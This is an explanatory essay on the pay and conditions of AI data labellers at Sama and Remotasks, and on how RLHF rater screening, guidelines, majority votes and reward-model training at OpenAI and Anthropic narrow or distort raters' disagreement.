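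The researchers at DeepMind gave themselves more time for such cases. They met weekly to rate examples of their own and discuss the ambiguous ones, and they consulted specialists about especially difficult cases. Four of them once debated whether Sparrow, the chatbot Anna was rating, had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice.

Anna earned about $14 an hour, with bonuses for high productivity. For each pair of answers, she had to choose the better one and explain her choice, even if both were "absolutely, ridiculously wrong". When both were bad, she could sometimes write a better answer herself, and did so about half the time. Her explanations and answers gave DeepMind more information than her choices alone would have, but they were still feedback. Dzieza does not mention any of the 1,500 people in the chat room for Anna's project taking part in the weekly meetings.

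### Prices that moved with the supply of workers

Remotasks paid from a few cents to several dollars per task. Scale told Dzieza that its economists set rates based on the project, the skills it required and the local cost of living. Former employees said pay also depended on the client's deadline and the number of available workers, rising when workers were scarce.

| Place | Earlier pay | Later pay |
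|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $5 to $10 an hour on average, when Remotasks arrived | $1 to $3 an hour by early 2023 |
| Philippines | Up to $200 a week; $10 a task on some projects | Less than one cent a task on some projects after rates fell in 2021 |
| United States | No earlier figure | $10 to $25 an hour in 2023, more for some specialists |

The figures come from workers and, for the Philippine task rates, from a former employee of Scale's local affiliate. They don't show what any one task paid over time, so some of the fall may reflect a change in the kind of work offered. But The Washington Post reported that Philippine rates dropped at around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, which fits the former employees' description of the pricing. The owner of an outsourcing firm that had worked with the affiliate called the result a "race to the bottom".

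Each new graduate of a boot camp like Joe's therefore competed with earlier graduates for the same tasks. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has trained recruits for several platforms, told the Pulitzer Center that more than 100 trainers in Kenya each had to bring 100 people a week into their boot camps, and that most recruits were not paid for their first month of work. He did not name the platform in that account, so the numbers may not describe Remotasks.

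A worker who objected to a low rate had little leverage in such a market, because each new recruit made it easier for the platform to replace anyone who left.

Demand for labels was also irregular. A developer may need thousands of workers while it trains a large model, then a few hundred, then a dozen specialists. Remotasks passed these fluctuations on to its workers. Victor found that new projects often appeared late at night, so he woke about every three hours to check his queue. By the end of 2022, Joe's former students reported that their queues were often empty, and Remotasks closed the Kenyan boot camps.

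In its statement, Scale described the same irregularity as flexibility. It said most workers were part-time or used Remotasks to supplement another income. It also cited an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 workers, in which over 80 per cent rated that flexibility at least four out of five and nearly three quarters gave their overall experience the same rating. The survey deserves some weight, because many students and parents do want work they can start and stop at will. But Scale didn't say how it chose the respondents or whether they included anyone whose account it had closed.

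### Payment only for accepted work

NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site* quotes the company's website as telling workers, "You're paid per accepted task." In the Philippines, a finished project passed through several levels of review before teams in the United States evaluated it. If a reviewer rejected the work, Remotasks could ask the worker to redo it, pay as little as 2 per cent of the original price, or pay nothing. Its terms allowed it to withhold payment, remove people from projects and close accounts over work it considered inaccurate.

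Of the 36 workers the Post interviewed, 34 said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for tasks they had completed. Charisse, 23, spent four hours on a task priced at $2 and received 30 cents. Jackie, 26, worked for three days on a project that he expected to pay $50 and got $12. That was $4 a day, below the minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region. Benz, 36, said he had built up more than $150 when Remotasks expelled him, and that he never received it.

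Scale replied that delays or interruptions to payments were "exceedingly rare". Thirty-six interviews can't disprove this for a workforce of at least 10,000 in the Philippines alone, especially since people with a grievance may be more willing to speak to a reporter. But the Post also gained access to Remotasks' internal messaging platform in July 2023, where supervisors regularly posted notices of late or missing payments, on some projects several times in a month. The supervisors sometimes blamed late or inaccurate work and sometimes gave no reason.

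Scale also said that trained specialists reviewed and responded to pay disputes, and that workers could use a 24-hour support team and an anonymous hotline. A former employee of the Philippine affiliate, who went by the nickname Doy, said he and his colleagues had passed complaints on to managers and Remotasks executives for years. He said executives sometimes told staff to say that the company was working on the problem even when it wasn't, or to refer workers to a help centre where it was well known that "filing a ticket" achieved nothing. Joseph, a worker in Cagayan de Oro, complained directly to his project supervisor in 2020 about tasks Remotasks hadn't paid for, and the next day he could not get into his account.

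According to these accounts, workers could complain in several ways but couldn't count on an answer. Fairwork (2023), which scored 15 online work platforms, assessed the rules similarly. It gave Remotasks one point out of ten, for measures against excessive competition and overwork. Remotasks got no points for paying for all completed work or for having a fair process when it punished workers. Fairwork withholds a point whenever it can't find enough evidence, so a low score doesn't by itself prove bad treatment. Scale said it was disappointed by the score and proud of the work it provided, which it had always designed to be "flexible, gig-based work".

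Remotasks had a reasonable case for checking work before paying for it. It could not watch hundreds of thousands of people working at home, and an unsupervised hourly wage would have rewarded anyone who left the computer running. Some workers did cut corners. One Kenyan told Dzieza that he used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes and held several accounts in different countries. But a platform can reject careless work and still tell the worker what was wrong and allow an appeal. Without an explanation or an appeal, a worker cannot tell whether they made a mistake or gave a reasonable answer that the reviewer disliked.

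Disagreeing with a reviewer could also cost a Remotasks worker the whole fee for a task, a higher stake than at Sama, where an agent's commission came to at most 12 cents an hour. Even weekly pay could be conditional. Scale AI advertised Remotasks work in Mexico to freelancers available for 40 hours a week at $125, or about $3.13 an hour, "if work meets quality standards".

### Real hourly pay

A price per task tells a worker rather little about what the job pays. For that, one has to include rejected tasks and the time spent on training, tests and reading the guidelines:

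Real hourly pay = earnings from accepted tasks ÷ all hours worked, including unpaid ones

In a hypothetical project, each task pays $0.50 and takes ten minutes, so the apparent wage is $3 an hour. A worker first spends two unpaid hours on the course, then completes 12 tasks in two hours, and a reviewer rejects two of them. The ten accepted tasks bring in $5 for four hours of work, so the real wage is $1.25 an hour.

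If the same worker spends 20 minutes on each task, perhaps to reread the guidelines or compare similar cases, the 12 tasks take four hours and the whole job takes six. If the reviewer still rejects two tasks, the worker earns $0.83 an hour.

| Case | Accepted tasks | All hours | Earnings | Real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks at ten minutes, two rejected | 10 | 4 | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| 12 tasks at twenty minutes, two rejected | 10 | 6 | $5.00 | $0.83 |
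| 12 tasks at twenty minutes, none rejected | 12 | 6 | $6.00 | $1.00 |
| 120 tasks at ten minutes, 20 rejected | 100 | 22 | $50.00 | $2.27 |

Extra care may prevent rejections, but in this example it doesn't pay for itself. Even if the slower worker gets every task accepted, the wage rises only to $1. The worker would break even at 14 minutes per task if that were enough to prevent both rejections, and would lose money by taking longer. A piece rate therefore rewards enough care to satisfy the reviewer, but not thinking about whether the reviewer's standard is right.

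Queries are even less attractive. In fifteen minutes at the faster pace, a worker with a full queue would expect to earn about 62 cents from other tasks, after allowing for rejections. If a question takes fifteen minutes to write and follow up, and the answer saves a single 50-cent task, the worker loses about 12 cents. If nobody answers, the worker loses the full 62 cents. The worker would gain if the reply helped with several later tasks, but most of the benefit goes to the client, who gets more consistent labels, and to other workers who face the same problem, while the person who asked bears the whole cost.

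Hourly pay also depends on how long a project lasts. Dzieza found that workers could spend hours on instructions and unpaid training only for the project to end after a dozen tasks, which they could not prevent through skill or effort. If the invented project had lasted for 120 tasks with the same rate of rejection, the two hours of training would have been spread over many more tasks, and the worker would have earned $2.27 an hour.

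The example is deliberately simple and assumes a high share of unpaid time. In Fairwork's 2023 survey of 752 workers in 94 countries, as summarised by Outsource Accelerator, workers spent about 26.8 per cent of their time on unpaid tasks such as job searches and tests. At that rate, a worker paid $3 for each paid hour would earn about $2.20 for each hour worked. The survey covered many platforms, including sites where freelancers bid for design or translation jobs, so the figure for Remotasks alone could be higher or lower. The result also depends on which hours are counted. Victor habitually woke at night to check for work, which would add unpaid time that he might not have considered work.

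By the same formula, Charisse's task had an apparent wage of 50 cents an hour and a real wage of seven and a half cents. Workers can only spend earnings that reach their bank account or digital wallet, so if a platform closes an account and keeps the balance, the real wage for the work that earned it is zero.

### The workers' own help groups

Workers eased some of these burdens by helping each other. Victor belonged to unofficial WhatsApp groups whose members told each other when a good task appeared. When he worked out how to do a new one, he would start a video call and show anyone who wanted to join. "It's a culture we have developed of helping each other," he told Dzieza, because nobody working alone could know all the tricks.

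In this way, the hour one person spent on a confusing guide could save many others an hour. This was generous of Victor, since the people he helped might take the next task before he did. It may also have been risky, because workers had been warned not to discuss projects with colleagues.

The groups helped people follow the guidelines but gave them no way to change the guidelines. When Dzieza mentioned his trouble with the traffic directors, Victor said everyone knew to avoid that task because it was too tricky and paid badly. Avoiding it was sensible, and if enough people did so, the pay might have risen. But it had the weakness that Hirschman saw in silent exit. Scale would have learned only that few people wanted the task, not that the instructions didn't cover directors on their lunch break.

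Workers also used the groups to talk about the work itself. Early in 2023 someone posted Perrigo's article about Sama in one of Victor's groups, and the members were angry that such profitable companies paid so little. One member predicted that people would remember the workers in the future, and another replied that they were "being treated worse than foot soldiers". Victor had been enthusiastic about AI and hoped to help bring about a future without work. He later realised that the instructions for one of his tasks were almost identical to OpenAI's, so he had probably been training ChatGPT too, for about $3 an hour.

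### The closure of March 2024

In early 2024, Remotasks was still something of a success story in Kenya. Pulse reported that President William Ruto visited a polytechnic in January and met Brian Kipchumba, a young man who earned money on the platform. In February, Ruto told Kipchumba's story at a summit in Dubai as an example of a villager who had found work in AI without a passport.

Some Kenyan workers were already unable to withdraw their earnings. Mophat Okinyi, who had labelled text at Sama and later worked for Remotasks, collected testimonies from them in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024). The problem began in December 2023, when AirTM, a payment service many of them used, announced that it was investigating money earned through Remotasks. AirTM later told them it was freezing their accounts because of claims that the funds had been improperly obtained, and it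 returned the money to Remotasks.

Remotasks then left Kenya. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) quotes from screenshots of the email Remotasks sent to users: "We are discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024." Remotasks removed them from their projects and promised to pay for completed work through the payment account on their profile. By the following Tuesday, people who tried to open the website there saw only a message that they had been blocked.

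Besides Kenya, Scale also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan and stopped accepting new ones in India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland, according to Jon Gold's summary of an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Alex (2024), in *African AI data workers are being locked out*, cited the journalist Karen Hao's reports of lockouts in Rwanda and South Africa too. Many workers discovered the closure only when they tried to log in. Scale blamed this on an administrative error, and said it had closed the platform in these places because of "enhanced security protocols".

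People who depended on the income felt the effects immediately. Chris, one of the workers Okinyi interviewed, could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Another, Ruth, lost money she had been saving for her newborn baby. Okinyi does not give a total for the frozen balances or say how many people lost money, so the testimonies are better evidence of the kind of harm than of its extent.

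Scale has since told CBS News, in *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, that it paid for any work done "in line with our community guidelines". Rojas's 2025 report for the news agency AFP, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, records the company's broader claim that workers had received payment for all completed tasks. In the same report, Scale acknowledged reducing its presence in Kenya but said it had closed accounts because their holders had broken its internal rules.

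Some of the workers had probably broken Scale's rules. In 2023, Dzieza found workers using proxy servers or false documents to get better-paid tasks meant for other countries, and Scale was already suspending accounts it caught doing this. But Scale's withdrawal from Kenya is not evidence that any particular worker there broke the rules, and the closing email that Musau quotes contained no accusations. The two explanations could both be true if Scale first closed individual accounts for breaches and then left Kenya altogether. Even so, an honest worker would not know whether a missing balance was a penalty or a mistake.

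If Scale paid only for work that complied with its guidelines, then it decided which workers had complied, and it kept or recovered the money of those who in its view had not. Kanyugi, by then vice-president of a Kenyan association of data labellers, told CBS that Remotasks used to close accounts the day before payday and cite a policy violation. A company might do this to avoid paying wages, or because it runs its fraud checks just before it releases payments. A worker with access to the evidence and an independent appeal could have found out which it was, but the former workers who spoke to CBS said they had no recourse. The company's promise to pay through the account on each worker's profile was of little use to anyone whose AirTM account remained frozen.

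### What remains of Remotasks

Remotasks was still operating after 2024. Rojas described it in 2025 as a working Scale subsidiary that paid about one cent for some tasks that could take hours, though Scale gave AFP much the same assurance about minimum wages that it had given SOMO. The Wikipedia article *Scale AI*, in a copy from March 2026, listed it as the subsidiary for computer vision and self-driving cars, alongside Outlier, Scale's platform for more specialised work. AI Gig Jobs' *Scale AI*, a listing for job seekers, describes Remotasks as "largely migrated to Outlier", which is plausible, but it offers no evidence. None of these sources gives the number of workers left.

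Workers who remain have somewhat better rules on paper. Fairwork (2025) raised Remotasks' score to two out of ten in its later ratings, adding a point for measures to protect workers' health and safety. Remotasks had agreed to pay for the time workers spend loading and reviewing a task before they start labelling, which reduces the unpaid hours in the formula above. It had also limited how many tasks one person could claim at once and stated that it would not punish anyone for declining work. Fairwork still awarded no points for full payment, the minimum wage or due process.

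Fairwork's survey for the same ratings suggests how common these problems are across platforms. Of the 776 workers surveyed, 31.2 per cent had at some point not been paid for work, and 40 per cent did not know an appeal process existed. Fairwork did not try to recruit a representative sample, and it did not publish separate percentages for Remotasks.

In its *Community Guidelines*, which were still online in March 2026, Remotasks promises to "make every effort" to give workers 30 days' notice of changes that affect their work or pay, and to warn them about changes to the availability of work "when feasible". A firm version of this promise would have helped Kenyan workers in March 2024, but the wording lets the company decide what is feasible. Remotasks also commits to "Contributor engagement" before it makes substantive changes to how it allocates tasks, but it doesn't say that it will answer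 workers' objections or act on them. Because this commitment only covers who gets the work, it gives workers no part in deciding what the labelling rules should be or whether a reviewer was right to reject an answer.

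## OpenAI's InstructGPT raters: how guidelines and quality checks limit disagreement

Most of what is known about Sama and Remotasks comes from workers and reporters, who could see little of what the clients did with the labels. OpenAI described the client's side of one early project, InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that researchers tuned with RLHF to follow users' instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explained how they chose their raters, what they told them and how they used the answers. The paper came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, so it describes early practice and is not a guide to what laboratories do now.

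### The raters and their screening test

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, the owner of Remotasks. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent of respondents, and Americans 17 per cent. Three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

The 19 raters who replied seem to have liked the job. About nine in ten said the pay was fair, nobody said it was unfair, and all were glad to have done the work. Those who did not reply may have been less happy, but this was a better job than the ones at Sama or on Remotasks. If these raters had little say over how InstructGPT behaved, bad pay is unlikely to be the reason.

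As a group, the raters had a large effect on the model. In later tests, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the smallest version's output to GPT-3's, though that version was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. But OpenAI had chosen the raters partly for how well they agreed with its researchers.

Candidates flagged sensitive passages, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75 per cent agreement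 and six out of seven for the written replies.

A cut-off of 75 per cent let candidates differ from the researchers on one item in four, but every difference lowered a candidate's score, whether it came from carelessness or from knowledge the researchers lacked. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group. But if a Bangladeshi candidate recognised an insult that the researchers had missed, flagging it would have counted as a disagreement.

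Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat, because one part of the pipeline works against another. Asking candidates which groups they understand can help find people who know things the designers don't, but scoring them against the designers' answers favours people who make the same judgements. Coyne considers the conflict in InstructGPT minor, which seems fair because the test had several parts and a flexible cut-off.

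Once at work, the raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so this is a little under halfway from chance to complete agreement. If 84 per cent of raters favoured one answer in every comparison and 16 per cent the other, any two raters would agree about 73 per cent of the time on average, so the agreement rate does not mean that 27 per cent of raters held a minority view.

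OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the first group, so the test does not appear to have made the first group unusually uniform. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In another check, the researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained a reward model on four of them. The model correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups used in training.

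These results suggest that InstructGPT had not simply learned the habits of a few individuals. They are weaker evidence about the general public, since everyone in the tests was a freelancer from one of two suppliers.

### Guidelines written by the researchers

The researchers wrote the guidelines and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The Sama labeller whose question about a rape scene has no recorded reply would have been better off under this arrangement. The researchers also revised the guidelines when they were confusing or inconsistent, and raters' questions may well have led to some of these changes. But the researchers alone decided whether to change a rule.

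The guidelines set the raters' priorities. Raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged answers for training, but they had to reverse that order when they judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explained that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

Suppose a user asks for a cruel message to send to a former friend. One answer supplies it and the other politely declines. A rater would probably have favoured the first answer under the training guidelines and the second in the final tests, without necessarily changing their own view of cruel messages. OpenAI set the training rule this way because teaching a model to refuse requests meant deciding which ones to refuse. The researchers left that for later work, since the risks differ between applications and a model might start to refuse harmless requests too.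 Still, someone who read only the training data might conclude that the raters did not mind cruelty.

The guidelines could also have unintended effects. The researchers told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and later suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. A rater who preferred a plain answer would have had to choose between following that preference and following the guideline.

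The rating form asked raters to score each answer from one to seven and tick boxes for problems such as harmful advice before ranking the answers from best to worst. A rater could have marked both replies to the fever question as harmful. But the reward model learned only from the rankings, so the less harmful reply would still have counted as the better answer. The form also encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped them when they trained the reward model.

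Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the raters' preferences shaped the model, and added that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also listed OpenAI's customers as an influence, who had supplied most of the requests, and noted that the customer waiting list had begun with OpenAI's own employees. Coyne reads this as a clear case of extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgement, and finds the same approach in earlier research on RLHF.

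### Anthropic's looser instructions

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a different choice at Anthropic, a rival AI developer. The researchers wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", and they mostly let their raters, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, interpret the words for themselves.

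The researchers identified the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 per cent of the early data and read their conversations with the model. They kept working with those who wrote well and explored varied subjects, rather than selecting raters for agreement. They guessed that such people would also be better judges of an answer. Coyne classes this as evidence because the researchers hoped to learn from the raters' independent judgement.

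When Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with their raters' on about 320 pairs of answers, the two groups agreed only about 63 per cent of the time. The material was different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 75 per cent cut-off, but a strict test of agreement would probably have excluded some of these raters. The researchers accepted the disagreement in the hope that a varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

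This freedom had limits, because Anthropic still set the question, told raters that lying isn't helpful, and asked those testing the model for dangerous behaviour to choose the more harmful answer. Raters could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Independent judgement also led to mistakes. Raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work, understandably, since the researchers did not expect them to check facts.

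The freedom to interpret a word did not give raters a voice either, since they could not insist that Anthropic use their interpretation. They did have some influence over their pay. The researchers kept in touch with the chosen Mechanical Turk workers by email and on Slack, a workplace messaging service. When workers reported that some models were slow to respond, which meant fewer tasks an hour, Anthropic raised the pay. Coyne says that Anthropic used the Slack channel to discuss hard cases and that this made the raters less independent. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, so it is unclear how much the researchers influenced the ratings through it.

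### How the reward model records disagreement

Both companies' reward models used the same formula, in which the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that 73 per cent of raters will choose A if A's score is higher by one, and 88 per cent if A's score is higher by two. Bai and colleagues checked such predictions against choices the model had not seen, and found the predictions very accurate when they trained the model only on judgements of helpfulness.

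During training, the developer adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. For a single pair of answers, A and B, with many recorded choices, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share of the choices to B's.

Suppose 70 per cent of the available raters prefer the longer answer (A) to the parent who asks about a child's fever, while 30 per cent prefer the shorter one (B) because a frightened parent needs to know at once what to do. The developer collects many judgements of this pair or similar pairs. If one rater judges each comparison, 70 per cent of the records favour A, and the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

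Now suppose three raters judge each comparison and the developer records only the majority's choice. A wins if at least two raters choose it, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4 per cent. The gap rises to 1.29.

Finally, suppose the developer's researchers prefer A and screen out many candidates who disagree with them, so that only 10 per cent of the remaining raters prefer B. If a majority vote of three raters decides each comparison, A now wins 97.2 per cent of the time, and the gap is 3.55.

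| Method | Raters who prefer B | Records that favour A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per comparison | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three raters | 30% | 78.4% | 1.29 |
| Screening, then majority of three | 10% | 97.2% | 3.55 |

With one rater per comparison, the records show the size of the minority but not its reasons, so the developer cannot tell whether the 30 per cent were thinking of frightened parents or clicking carelessly. Taking the majority vote of three raters also discards many of the minority's choices. In this example, 63 per cent of the groups of three would be split, but their records would look the same as those of unanimous groups.

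Screening has a larger effect. Even with one rater per comparison, it would raise the gap from 0.85 to 2.20. The damage is also harder to undo, because a developer that kept every vote could later count the minority's, but it has no votes from people it never hired.

OpenAI followed only part of this invented procedure for InstructGPT. To save money, it had only one rater judge most comparisons, so a dissenting choice usually went into the data unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues noted that using several raters would have helped them identify where people disagreed, which is true as long as the developer keeps the individual votes. OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with each other at least as much as its screened ones, so the fall from 30 to 10 per cent is only an illustration and should not be read as an estimate of the effect of OpenAI's screening test.

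Even if a reward model records the minority's preference accurately, the chatbot may not preserve it. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it had started with. In theory, if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model will favor A by odds of exp(gap/β) to one, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β were 1, a gap of 0.85 would reproduce the raters' split of 70 to 30. OpenAI set β at 0.02, which has the same effect as making the gap 50 times larger, so in theory the tuned model would virtually always give answer A. Real training need not go that far, and this calculation leaves out another component of OpenAI's objective. But the tuning clearly pushes toward the majority's answer, and three parents in ten might never see the kind of answer they would have preferred.

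Whether this matters depends on what the company uses the raters for. If they are applying the company's taste in tone, Coyne thinks it reasonable to treat their disagreement as noise and keep only the majority's choice. But if the company wants to know what a community finds offensive, it is trying to measure the proportion who object.

### Categories set by the client

Clients prevent some disagreement by choosing the categories before workers label anything. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe this at two image-labelling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They spent several weeks at the firms in 2019 and conducted 24 interviews with workers, managers and engineers, including some at other companies. The Argentine firm employed young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and the Bulgarian firm gave freelance work to refugees and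 migrants from the Middle East.

In Sofia, workers labelled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. They chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client had supplied the software, the categories and step-by-step instructions. Eva, the firm's founder, believed the client was building a tool for insurers, but Ali, who briefed the workers and checked their labels, did not know what the labels were for and had not asked.

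When workers labelled similar damage differently, Ali brought them into the office to practise together. Eva called these sessions "alignment meetings" and said they were worth the cost because they led to "the standardization of everyone's understanding". Inconsistent labels would have made the client's tool less reliable. But two people can reasonably disagree about how serious a dent is, and if insurers used the tool to settle claims, the label might affect how much a driver received. The client may have had repair bills that justified its scale. Workers who didn't know what the labels were for or why the scale was set as it was could not point out a case where it was unfair.

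Miceli and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to labellers' personal biases and too little to the power of clients and managers. Over time, they say, people come to see the client's categories as natural, and it becomes hard to notice that they were chosen. The car project supports this argument, though two small firms are too few to show how common the pattern is.

In one Buenos Aires project, which the researchers describe as an exception, a large company asked the Argentine firm to count vehicles in video from a petrol station and left the categories to the workers. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Labellers then suggested pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and their team leader and a quality analyst approved the additions. The labellers had a direct influence on the categories that hardly any of the other workers in these cases had.

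But they didn't entirely welcome it. They worried about what the client expected, and a reviewer called Elisabeth said, "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity". The client was testing several firms before choosing one, so the firm could have lost the contract if the client disliked its categories, even if they were sensible. It would have helped the labellers if they could have asked the client what the count was for.

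### AI judges and written principles

A developer can also avoid disagreement between raters by using a language model as the judge. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives example prompts for such a model. One describes the model as "an expert rater of harmful Assistant responses", lists three kinds of harm to consider, and requires a yes or a no. Another has the model predict which of two answers Reddit users would upvote. The Sama labeller's question would not arise under the first prompt, because the model must answer yes or no even if the rule does not fit the case.

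Anthropic's researchers developed a version of this method called Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Coyne argues that this gives the designers more control over the standard. An instruction to avoid harm leaves a human rater much to decide, while a specific principle already contains some of the preferences of the people who wrote it. The model applies the principle using what it has learned from human writing, so its judgments may also reflect how ordinary people use words such as "cruel" or "dangerous".

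The remaining disagreements are mostly about what the principles should be. This could be an improvement if the developer publishes the principles, because outsiders can criticise a written principle more easily than thousands of separate ratings. But raters gain no influence over the rules unless the developer asks them to help write the principles. Some projects have invited members of the public to do so.

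Human judgement is still necessary despite these methods. In 2026 Coyne still described RLHF as the dominant way to train models on preferences. Companies also collect choices from their customers. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) show ChatGPT asking a user to pick the better of two replies, and presume that OpenAI will use the answer for training. Such users have probably not read any guidelines, so they may disagree more freely than paid raters, but they too choose between answers the company has selected.

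### Whether raters who apply a policy need a say

OpenAI could defend its treatment of the InstructGPT raters by comparing them to teachers hired to mark exams. An examination board gives its markers a marking scheme, trains them on sample essays and stops using those who ignore the scheme. Few people would say that the markers deserve a vote on the syllabus, and pupils could reasonably complain if each marker used a different standard. OpenAI could argue that the raters sold a skilled service, that the company was responsible for the product, and that forty freelancers who had passed a test had no obvious right to decide how a chatbot should treat everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues said that the group did not represent the people who would use the model or be affected by it.

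Anthropic's results give this defence some further support. The researchers trained their largest reward model to predict the raters' choices, yet its choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the raters' did. If the raters had shared a consistent view of helpfulness that differed from the researchers', the model should have learned it and its choices should have differed from the researchers' just as often. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been inconsistency that averaged out over many choices. But the model had also gone through an earlier stage of preference training before it learned from these raters, which may have brought it closer to the researchers' view. The difference was also small and came from only about 320 comparisons, so it does not show that the raters had nothing of their own to contribute.

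The comparison with examiners also shows the limits of the defence. Markers don't set the syllabus, but they can report a faulty question, and a sensible board wants to know before it issues the results. Raters who read one overcautious answer after another were likewise well placed to warn OpenAI about the rule on uncertainty. OpenAI could easily have promised to answer such warnings from a team of 40 that already shared a chat room with its researchers. Keeping that promise would be much harder on a platform like Remotasks, with hundreds of thousands of workers, although many of them would presumably raise the same points.

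The defence also depends on raters knowing whose judgement to apply. If they don't, some will follow what they take to be company policy, others their own opinion, and others what they think the public would say. Coyne calls this fragmentation and cites InstructGPT's instruction to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. The criticism is a little harsh, since the guidelines defined all three words at length and explained how to weigh them against each other. But for borderline cases in the final tests, OpenAI told raters to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". That question encourages raters to apply their personal preferences, and OpenAI had selected these raters for agreeing with its researchers.

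In Coyne's third failure mode, misattribution, a company presents a model's behaviour as the view of independent experts or of the public, even though it picks raters who agree with its staff and overrules those who don't. Coyne compares the apparent shift of blame for the company's decisions to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham.

Coyne does not accuse any particular company of misattribution, and the charge would not fit the InstructGPT paper well. In it, Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. They also said this group was not necessarily the right one to consult.

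A company that says its raters need no say because they apply its policy has to present the policy as its own, and can't also cite those raters as proof that the public shares its values. In the fever example, three raters in ten preferred the shorter answer before the screening and the majority votes. Afterwards, 97 per cent of the developer's records favoured the longer one. The developer could truthfully report that figure, but most readers would take it to mean that almost everyone preferred the longer answer.

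## Whether haste, strain and borrowed accounts change the ratings

Poor working conditions could also affect the model itself, if tired or distressed raters choose different answers from rested ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) proposed a way to look for this effect in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They define a rater's state as mood, attention and self-control during the work, as opposed to lasting traits such as beliefs or nationality. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that preference raters' states have changed in this way, or that such a change has entered any particular model's training data.

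### The proposal to audit raters' state

Strain could affect preference data in two ways. Someone who labels violent text for a filter may still be distressed when they later compare chatbot answers, or the answers they compare may concern suicide or abuse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour answers that comfort the user at once, validate the user's feelings unconditionally, and put off practical advice. A model trained on these choices would respond this way to people in distress, but not to people asking for plain facts.

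The direction of this shift is the least certain part of the proposal. It draws on research suggesting that distress makes people seek closeness and that people use their mood to guide their judgments. But an exhausted rater might just as easily lose patience with a long, sympathetic answer and prefer a short one with a helpline number.

Even a modest shift in ratings could matter. Suppose rested raters split evenly between a comforting answer and a practical one, while strained raters, who make a fifth of the judgements, choose the comforting one 65 per cent of the time. The comforting answer then wins 53 per cent of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. With the penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an ideally tuned model would in theory favour the comforting answer by about 400 to one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their own figures only as illustrations.

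Ordinary carelessness would make ratings more random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a model in which a rater's commitment multiplies the reward gap. If commitment halved in the fever example, the 70 to 30 split would become about 60 to 40, but the longer answer would still win. Shared strain, by contrast, could change which answer wins, and hiring more raters under the same conditions would not correct it. Inter-rater agreement might not reveal the shift, because raters whose preferences have shifted together still agree. Screening for agreement before hiring would not reveal it either, because the shift happens later.

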